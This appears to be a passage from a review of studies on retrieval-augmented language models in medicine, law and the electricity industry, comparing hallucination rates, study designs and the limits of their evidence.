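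With the restriction, correct answers rose from 60% to 78% for the basic version, from 80% to 88% for a stronger one, and from 81% to 89% for the strongest. The share of wrong answers hardly changed for the two stronger versions, so their gains came mainly from fewer incomplete or slightly inaccurate answers. Both conditions used retrieval, so the experiment measures the benefit of better sources, not of retrieval itself.

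The neurology questions came from the Academy's guidelines, so the restricted search covered the documents that the answer key was based on. Vollmer and colleagues also took their reference answers from the guideline that the system searched, so a model could lose points for sound advice based on another country's guideline.

The wording of the questions and prompt may also have raised the hallucination rate of models without retrieval. Seventeen of the 50 questions were about the strength of a recommendation or its evidence, and every model's prompt included an instruction to give recommendation grades where possible. Without the guideline, a model has to recall the grade from training, guess it or leave it out. Some of the hallucinations in the 42% figure may therefore be wrong grades rather than dangerous advice. Agreement with the guideline is still worth measuring for a hospital that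 has adopted it.

Kim and colleagues' reference answers came from existing question sets and did not depend on the collection, so repeating a retrieved passage was less likely to earn credit. The questions were also more general, so the models could answer more of them correctly from memory, and there were more correct answers that retrieval could make wrong.

The models' age seems to matter less. Kim and colleagues used models from 2024, and Vollmer and colleagues used newer ones, but older models also improved greatly with a small, authoritative collection. In *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025) asked 85 questions about two German guidelines, one on stroke and one on narrowing of the carotid arteries in the neck. With retrieval, GPT-4o-mini's share of correct answers rose from 20.0% to 57.6%,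 and its share of wrong answers fell from 32.9% to 15.3%. The rest were inaccurate or incomplete.

The system often missed the right text even though it had only two guidelines to search. Vach and colleagues examined all 50 wrong answers from four models with retrieval and traced 40 of them to the search. Some retrieved passages were about surgery on the artery when the question was about inserting a stent, and some tables had become unreadable. The system used embedding search alone, without the keyword search and reranking that Vollmer and colleagues used.

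*Retrieval-augmented generation salvages poor performance from large language models* (Perkins, Anderson and Spies, 2025) reports large gains even though the questions did not come from the searched document. Two models answered 70 multiple-choice microbiology questions from a self-assessment book, with and without text retrieved from a separate reference manual. Retrieval raised GPT-4's accuracy from 71.4% to 90.0% and Claude 3 Sonnet's from 58.6% to 92.9%.

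Retrieval also caused both models to get three questions wrong that they had previously got right. One was about which organisms laboratories commonly look for in spinal fluid using a genetic test. The models chose "all of the above" because the manual described such a test for each organism. For GPT-4, retrieval therefore made at least 3 of 50 correct answers wrong and corrected at least 16 of 20 wrong ones.

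These studies suggest that the document collection and the kind of question explain more of the difference than the age of the models, but they cannot show how much each contributes. A more direct test would be to ask the same models the 50 cancer questions while retrieving from Kim and colleagues' library instead of the guideline.

### What the pooled effect of 1.35 measures

Vollmer and colleagues compare their results with a 2025 meta-analysis by Liu, McCoy and Wright, which combined clinical studies of models with and without retrieval. The pooled effect was 1.35 in favour of retrieval (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53).

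*Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis* (Rewthamrongsris, Thongchotchat and colleagues, 2025) describes its result as an improvement "by a factor of 1.35". This figure is an odds ratio, where the odds are the number of correct answers divided by the number of incorrect ones. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly has odds of 60/40, or 1.5. Multiplying by 1.35 gives about 2.03, which corresponds to 67% correct. A reader could easily take the phrase to mean 35% more correct answers, which would turn 60% into 81%.

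The results of individual studies vary far more widely than the pooled confidence interval of 1.19 to 1.53. Calculated from the published percentages, the odds ratio is about 5.4 for GPT-4o-mini on the two German guidelines, and 3.6 for GPT-4 and 9.2 for Claude 3 Sonnet on the microbiology questions. For GPT-4o in Kim and colleagues' study, it is about 0.8 if only answers without a false statement count as correct. The interval describes uncertainty about the average, so a new system's result could fall outside it. A clinic would learn more from its own test or from a study with a similar document collection and similar questions.

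### Contrast agents and preventive antibiotics

*Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation* (Wada, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) used 100 invented requests for advice about iodine-based contrast agents, which make blood vessels and organs easier to see in a CT scan. One radiologist found hallucinations in 8% of the answers from an 11-billion-parameter Llama model without retrieval and in none with it. For a child weighing 15 kg, the model alone recommended a total of 5–10 mL of contrast agent, but with retrieval it recommended 22.5–30 mL, based on the child's weight.

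Zero errors in 100 answers is still compatible with a true error rate of about 3%. Wada and colleagues also explain that "zero hallucinations" means the answers contained no clinically dangerous misinformation, though they were not necessarily all perfect. Vollmer and colleagues' judge would have flagged less serious errors too.

Three commercial models produced no hallucinations on the same requests, even without retrieval. On average, the radiologist ranked all three above Llama with retrieval. Three AI judges preferred Llama with retrieval to the commercial model GPT-4o mini, partly because they also rewarded speed. Privacy is the strongest reason to use retrieval here, because a hospital can run Llama, the smaller model, on its own computers without sending patient data elsewhere.

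Rewthamrongsris and colleagues tested language models' advice on which dental patients need antibiotics to prevent infective endocarditis, an infection of the heart. They asked each of 28 true-or-false questions five times, and the models could retrieve text from a 2021 American Heart Association guideline. They compared three models' scores with those from their earlier study, which did not use retrieval. GPT-4o scored 78.6% in both studies, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower with retrieval.

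Neither fall was statistically significant. When the prompt began by telling the model that it was an experienced dentist, Gemini scored higher with retrieval than without, though this difference was not significant either. The runs with and without retrieval also took place at different times, so changes to the models could have affected the comparison.

Later papers have treated the falls in accuracy as firmer evidence than they are. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as a case in which retrieval reduced two models' accuracy, without mentioning that the falls could be due to chance. In a letter to the journal, *Re: Evaluating RAG-LLMs for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, Mourão and Juliasse (2026) also write that retrieval degraded the two models. More usefully, they argue that such scores depend on the whole system, including the prompt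 and the search settings, so researchers need to publish all of these.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 42.1% with retrieval, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. The scoring may explain this, because the researchers counted refusals and expressions of uncertainty as wrong, and the model may often have declined to choose. The guideline puts much of its advice on antibiotics in tables, which the system may have failed to retrieve in a readable form. If so, some of the answers marked wrong could have been appropriate responses to missing evidence.

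### Patient care and missing answers

None of these studies measured whether retrieval led to better treatment or fewer injuries. The closest is a pilot by Rewthamrongsris and colleagues, in which ten dental trainees answered the 28 questions on their own and then, at least a month later, with a retrieval system. The average score fell from 82.9% to 79.3% among the five undergraduates and rose from 85.0% to 86.4% among the five postgraduates, but neither change was significant.

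Both groups took about 70% longer with the system, partly because the model needed around 40 seconds per question. No group worked with the guideline itself, so the pilot can't show whether the system was better than looking up the answer. The pilot also tested trainees on a questionnaire, whereas a doctor with a patient has to decide what to ask, notice a wrong answer and act in time.

Omissions can matter as much as false statements in patient care. Krump, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Eight Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Large Language Models' Responses to Clinical Questions*, put 12 questions to eight commercial tools that search the medical literature. None of the tools consistently included all the key concepts in its answers. ChatGPT had compiled the list of concepts from the tools' own answers, so the test could not detect any concept that all eight had missed.

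There is also little evidence on how well retrieval works with a hospital's own documents. *Retrieval-augmented generation in medicine* (2026), a review, found that most research uses public data. Wada and colleagues report that retrieval helped most with questions about institutional protocols or recent updates to guidelines. Retrieval from private documents is therefore promising, but their study used invented requests, so it is weak evidence of how well this would work in a real hospital.

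The studies also provide little evidence of how systems respond when the collection lacks the answer. Vollmer et al., Vach et al., Masanneck et al. and Rewthamrongsris et al. all wrote their questions from guidelines that the systems could search. A system could do well on such questions even if it never declined to answer. In practice, a doctor may ask about a drug approved after the guideline was published, or about a patient whose combination of diseases the guideline does not cover.

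In Kim and colleagues' study, the search happened to find nothing relevant for 31% of the questions, but the experts graded whether the answers were true and complete, not whether the models should have declined to answer. Rossi and colleagues tested models after deleting entries from a shipbuilder's manuals. Their test would be easy to repeat in medicine because Vollmer and colleagues have published their search system and questions. Researchers could remove the chapter on radiotherapy, ask the radiotherapy questions again, and count how often each model answers that the guideline does not contain the information.

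## Evidence from law, nuclear power and electricity grids

Most of the medical studies took their questions from guidelines that the system could search. A large test of legal research tools instead used questions from across US law, and the tools made many errors. Recent engineering studies have mostly measured how well a system finds text, so they provide less evidence about whether its answers are right.

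### Legal research tools in 2024

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate legal research in the United States. Both sell tools that retrieve legal documents and have a language model answer from them, and both have advertised retrieval as a protection against hallucination. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of these tools in spring 2024 and put the same questions to GPT-4 without retrieval.

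The team publicly registered its 202 questions before the test, so it could not pick them to suit the results. Eighty were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams, and 70 concerned rules that differ between courts or had changed. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as which judge wrote an opinion. The last 22 contained a false premise. One asked for a case establishing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels.

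Magesh and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it contains a false statement or cites a source that does not support a key statement. In their example of the second fault, an answer correctly states that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. Without a citation, the same answer would count as incomplete, as a refusal would, and would not add to the hallucination rate. The source must also be the law that applies, so an answer that accurately repeats a case from the wrong state still counts as a hallucination.

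The table shows the results, with the average length of each tool's answers, excluding refusals.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 19% | 62% | 17–19% | 175 words |

GPT-4 hallucinated on about 43% of the questions. With 202 questions, these rates have a margin of error of roughly 5 to 7 percentage points. The researchers graded the answers by hand. Another grader, who had not seen the first grades, regraded 48 answers and agreed on 85% of them (a kappa of 0.77).

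Ask Practical Law AI scores about the same as Lexis+ AI on this measure only because it answered so few questions fully. Excluding incomplete answers, the hallucination rate is 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw's tool and nearly half for Ask Practical Law AI. When the two Thomson Reuters tools answered, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

Ask Practical Law AI gave many incomplete answers because it searches about 90,000 documents by the company's own lawyers, but no cases or statutes, and most of the questions went beyond what those documents covered. In medicine, a small expert collection worked well when the questions came from the same guideline as the collection.

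Westlaw's answers were the longest, which gave them more room for errors. If both main tools made errors at the same rate per word, Lexis+ AI's 21% would rise to about 31% at the length of Westlaw's answers. Length could therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

### Real cases cited for the wrong law

A lawyer can detect an invented case by looking it up. Many of the errors in this test were harder to notice because the case existed but did not support the answer. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the claim that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the money, but the court had decided the opposite. Another of the tool's answers was that a federal appeals court had found a law unconstitutional, but the defendant had made that argument and the court had rejected it.

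Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws, which the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. The case it cited was real and still valid, but the tool relied on that case's description of the old test.

The tools also confused the ranks of courts. Westlaw's tool answered that Nebraska's highest court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. When asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI named a real case by someone else. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, a claim that was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents.

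The tools were most accurate on the questions with false premises, so trick questions do not explain the high error rates. In one case, Lexis+ AI corrected the premise and cited the updated statute. Hallucinations were slightly more common on questions about particular courts or recent changes, but they were also frequent on general research questions.

Magesh and colleagues give several reasons why retrieval is difficult in law. Two passages can have nearly the same wording even though only one applies to the court and date in question. A model may also have trained on far more text about a general rule than about an exception, and so apply the general rule even when the exception is in the prompt. The same risk arises with a hospital's stricter dose limit, although the study did not test this risk separately.

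Document labels may not be enough to prevent such errors. Westlaw's tool could draw on KeyCite, the company's system for marking how later courts have treated a case. It still attributed a ruling to the full Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, when three of the court's judges had made the ruling and the full court had overruled it.

### What the comparison with GPT-4 leaves open

The difference between GPT-4 and the legal tools does not measure what retrieval adds. The researchers told GPT-4 to cite cases and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. Hedging is often appropriate when a model has no documents, so this instruction probably raised GPT-4's hallucination rate. The legal tools used their vendors' instructions, which the researchers could not see.

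Westlaw's tool is the closest match because it also appears to use GPT-4, though possibly a different version. Its hallucination rate was about 10 percentage points lower than GPT-4's. Lexis+ AI's rate was 16 points lower than Westlaw's, although both tools use retrieval and could search the cases and statutes needed for the questions. The choice of model, search method and instructions may therefore matter as much as whether a tool uses retrieval. Separating these effects would require a paired test of a single product.

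### Legal tools in 2026

The 2024 rates do not describe the tools lawyers use now. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) lists two newer products that the study did not cover, Protégé from LexisNexis (January 2025) and CoCounsel from Westlaw (August 2025). Both companies disputed the study's findings, and Thomson Reuters said its own tests had found a lower hallucination rate. LLRX quotes a legal blog's objection that the vendors relied on unpublished internal data.

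Mistakes with real cases have continued. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a federal appeals court found that a brief a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. One brief can't establish an error rate, and the staff may have caused some of the errors. The court held the lawyer responsible for checking the work, whatever tool had produced it.

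### A randomised trial with law students

A lawyer can correct a tool's answer before using it, so the quality of the finished work matters too. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured this. Senior law students from the universities of Minnesota and Michigan completed six tasks, such as drafting a persuasive letter and analysing a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit.

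Each student did two tasks without AI, two with Vincent AI (a legal tool that uses retrieval) and two with o1-preview (an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering). The researchers assigned these conditions at random. They graded the work for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism, according to Law Quadrangle (2025), the Michigan law school's magazine.

Both tools improved quality on four of the six tasks and raised productivity on five, with significant productivity gains of 50% to 130%. A gain of 100% means twice as much output in the same time. The working-paper version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* gave separate ranges, about 38% to 115% for Vincent and 34% to 140% for o1-preview.

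Students who used o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also introduced some hallucinations. Students who used Vincent produced about as many hallucinations as those who worked without AI. This result doesn't contradict the high error rates in the 2024 test, because the students could correct or discard the tool's mistakes before handing in their work. But if hallucinations were rare in both the Vincent and no-AI groups, the trial could have missed a modest difference between them.

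Like the 2024 test, the trial compares products. The trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry, 2024), describes Vincent as software built on GPT-4o with extra legal features. Retrieval, the different model or those other features may explain why Vincent's users had fewer hallucinations than o1-preview's. A group using GPT-4o alone would have helped to separate these explanations. OpenAI and vLex, which owned Vincent, provided free access but did not fund the trial.

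Reports differ on the number of participants. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives 127, based on the working paper. Clio, which now sells Vincent, gives 137 for the published version in *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*. The published abstract doesn't give the number of participants, but its productivity figures differ from those in the working paper, so the team may have added participants or changed its analysis. A difference of ten students would hardly affect the conclusions.

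### Three systems for the electricity industry

Ontario Power Generation operates nuclear power stations, but the filings in the system that de Costa and colleagues describe concern electricity prices, not reactor safety. Several of the same researchers built a second system for the company. *AI-Assisted Knowledge Access for Legacy Enterprise Asset Management in Energy Operations* (Mercier, de Costa and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of that system on questions about equipment and maintenance records. *Seed-Anchored Budget-Bounded Graph Rendering for Question Answering* (Manoharan and Sehgal, 2026) reports tests at the Electric Power Research Institute in the United States, using questions about computer models of electricity grids.

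| System | Collection | Test | Grading | Same model without retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price filings | Filings with Ontario's energy regulator | 14 runs, 6 of them on the filings | No grading of accuracy | Not measured |
| Asset records | Vendor manuals, database descriptions, internal procedures | 30 questions, 9 users | Reviewers and users | Not measured |
| Grid models | Standard test models of grids | 100 questions in the main test | A program with an answer key | Not measured |

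#### Price filings

The Ontario system originally ran a single search, and later let the model search repeatedly. In the latest version, the model first plans a series of smaller questions. It can pass one of these to a second model, which reads the relevant documents and returns a summary, so the main model's prompt doesn't fill up with text. The main model also writes short programs to search the filings and do calculations.

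De Costa and colleagues rate the three versions as poor, moderate and strong on questions that need several documents. They based these ratings on their experience with the system and did not run the same questions through each version. They also conclude that improving retrieval is better than fine-tuning for such a collection, but they did not test a fine-tuned model.

Their records show that the latest version made 67 searches and opened a full document only 7 times. The paper reports that all six runs on the filings were "successful", but it does not define success or compare the answers with an answer key. Even if all six answers were correct, the true failure rate could be as high as 39%. The longest run took under four minutes, whereas complex questions typically take 10 to 20 minutes, so the sample may have included few of the hardest questions.

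#### Asset records

The second system helps staff use old software for managing equipment, purchases and repairs. They may need to know which database table stores a work request, or which screen to open to change a design. The model learned little about these tables and screen codes in training, so the system searches vendor manuals, descriptions of the database and the company's procedures.

Mercier and colleagues compared the assistant with the usual method, in which staff search the same sources by hand. With the assistant, precision at 5 rose from 56% to 72%, the median task time fell from 14.2 to 8.3 minutes, and the share of navigation questions answered with the correct screen rose from 61% to 79%.

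The team tested five of these improvements, including those in precision and correct navigation, and none was statistically significant. It had to run the tests on summary figures because the original paired results were not available. Some of the time saved may have come from users becoming familiar with the questions. The team recommends measuring agreement between reviewers in the next study to show how reliable the relevance ratings are.

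Mercier and colleagues credit most of the improvement in answers to better descriptions of the tables and fields, with consistent abbreviations. Terminology lists have also helped in other technical collections, but the team did not publish results with and without the descriptions. The remaining failures came from outdated procedures, vague questions, ambiguous terms and screens with nearly identical codes.

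#### Grid models

A grid model lists components such as lines and transformers, their properties, and the connections between them. Manoharan and Sehgal converted these models into text and gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at most 8,000 characters of that text per question. In the ordinary method, the text describes all the nearby components before it lists any connections. A busy substation may have hundreds of nearby components, whose descriptions use up the limit before the connections appear.

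The method changes only the order in which text is added. It starts with the description of the component in the question and that component's direct connections, then adds text about components further away until it reaches the limit of 8,000 characters. If the description and direct connections fit within that limit, the method always includes them.

In the main test of 100 questions, accuracy rose from 45% to 97%. It rose from 86% to 96% on questions about a single property, such as a transformer's voltage, and from 4% to 98% on questions about connections.

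An earlier set of 50 connection questions shows why. With the ordinary method, the necessary text survived for only three questions, and those were the only three the model answered correctly. This suggests that it knew almost nothing about these grids from training and would have done badly without retrieval. However, the prompts for the other 47 questions were full of unhelpful text, so they are not a true closed-book test.

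The size of the improvement depends heavily on the 8,000-character limit. The text version of one of the larger grids has roughly 85,000 characters, which many current models could read in full. Plain keyword search over the text versions also scored between 86% and 98%, so developers may not need the new ordering if their search is already good. However, the main questions came from the same data that the system searched, which favours keyword search.

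Manoharan and Sehgal also wrote 100 questions in the style of a grid operator. On a grid where the limit often cut off the answer, their method scored 83%, compared with 42% for the ordinary method. On another grid, where the limit mattered less, the scores were 62% and 57%, but the difference was not significant.

The study also shows how easily the grading of engineering answers can go wrong. The original grading program accepted a matching number even if the unit was wrong. After correcting this, the researchers regraded 13,402 answers and changed 154 of the grades. They dropped one set of questions because up to 5,488 points in the grid shared a name, so the expected answers did not identify one specific point.

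Some questions need a calculation more than a retrieved passage. On the larger grids, the new ordering answered at most half of the counting questions, and no retrieval method found the component with the highest value of a property. Manoharan and Sehgal recommend sending such questions to a database query. In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) propose that a system should report a number only if a trusted program has calculated it and the result passes a check. In their electric-vehicle charging test, this approach left 7.5 to 9.5 times less energy demand unmet than a language model alone. That comparison measures the effect of adding a calculation tool, not retrieved text.

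### What search scores leave unknown about safety

Precision at 5 measures whether the search found relevant text, not whether the model then gave the right value. Studies that do check answers often combine outcomes with very different consequences. Mercier and colleagues report that 7% of responses "failed or abstained", which includes unusable answers and deliberate refusals. Manoharan and Sehgal count refusals as wrong, so the 3% of answers marked wrong in their main test could all have been refusals, or all false values that an operator might act on.

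Comparisons between search methods have the same limitation unless someone also grades the answers. Manoharan and Sehgal cite 2025 studies of mobile networks and manufacturing in which searching a graph of linked facts had an advantage. These results help a developer choose a search method, but they don't measure how often workers would receive a dangerous instruction.

Testing the same model without retrieval matters more for published standards or physics, which the model may already know, than for private data, such as a company's unpublished screen codes. In Radha and colleagues' fusion test, only the weaker model clearly benefited from retrieved evidence. De Costa and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Anwar and colleagues in which retrieval improved answers about nuclear topics compared with prompting alone.

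None of the three electricity studies tested instructions for operating a reactor or isolating live equipment, so their results can't show how often a system would omit a safety step, give a limit for the wrong machine, or answer when the procedure is missing. They also don't show whether a worker would notice the error in time.

A company could learn more from the kind of test that Mercier and colleagues ran by repeating the 30 questions, once without retrieval and once with the relevant document removed. An engineer could then mark which wrong answers could cause harm. Even if none of the 30 answers were harmful, the true rate of harmful answers could still be about 10%.
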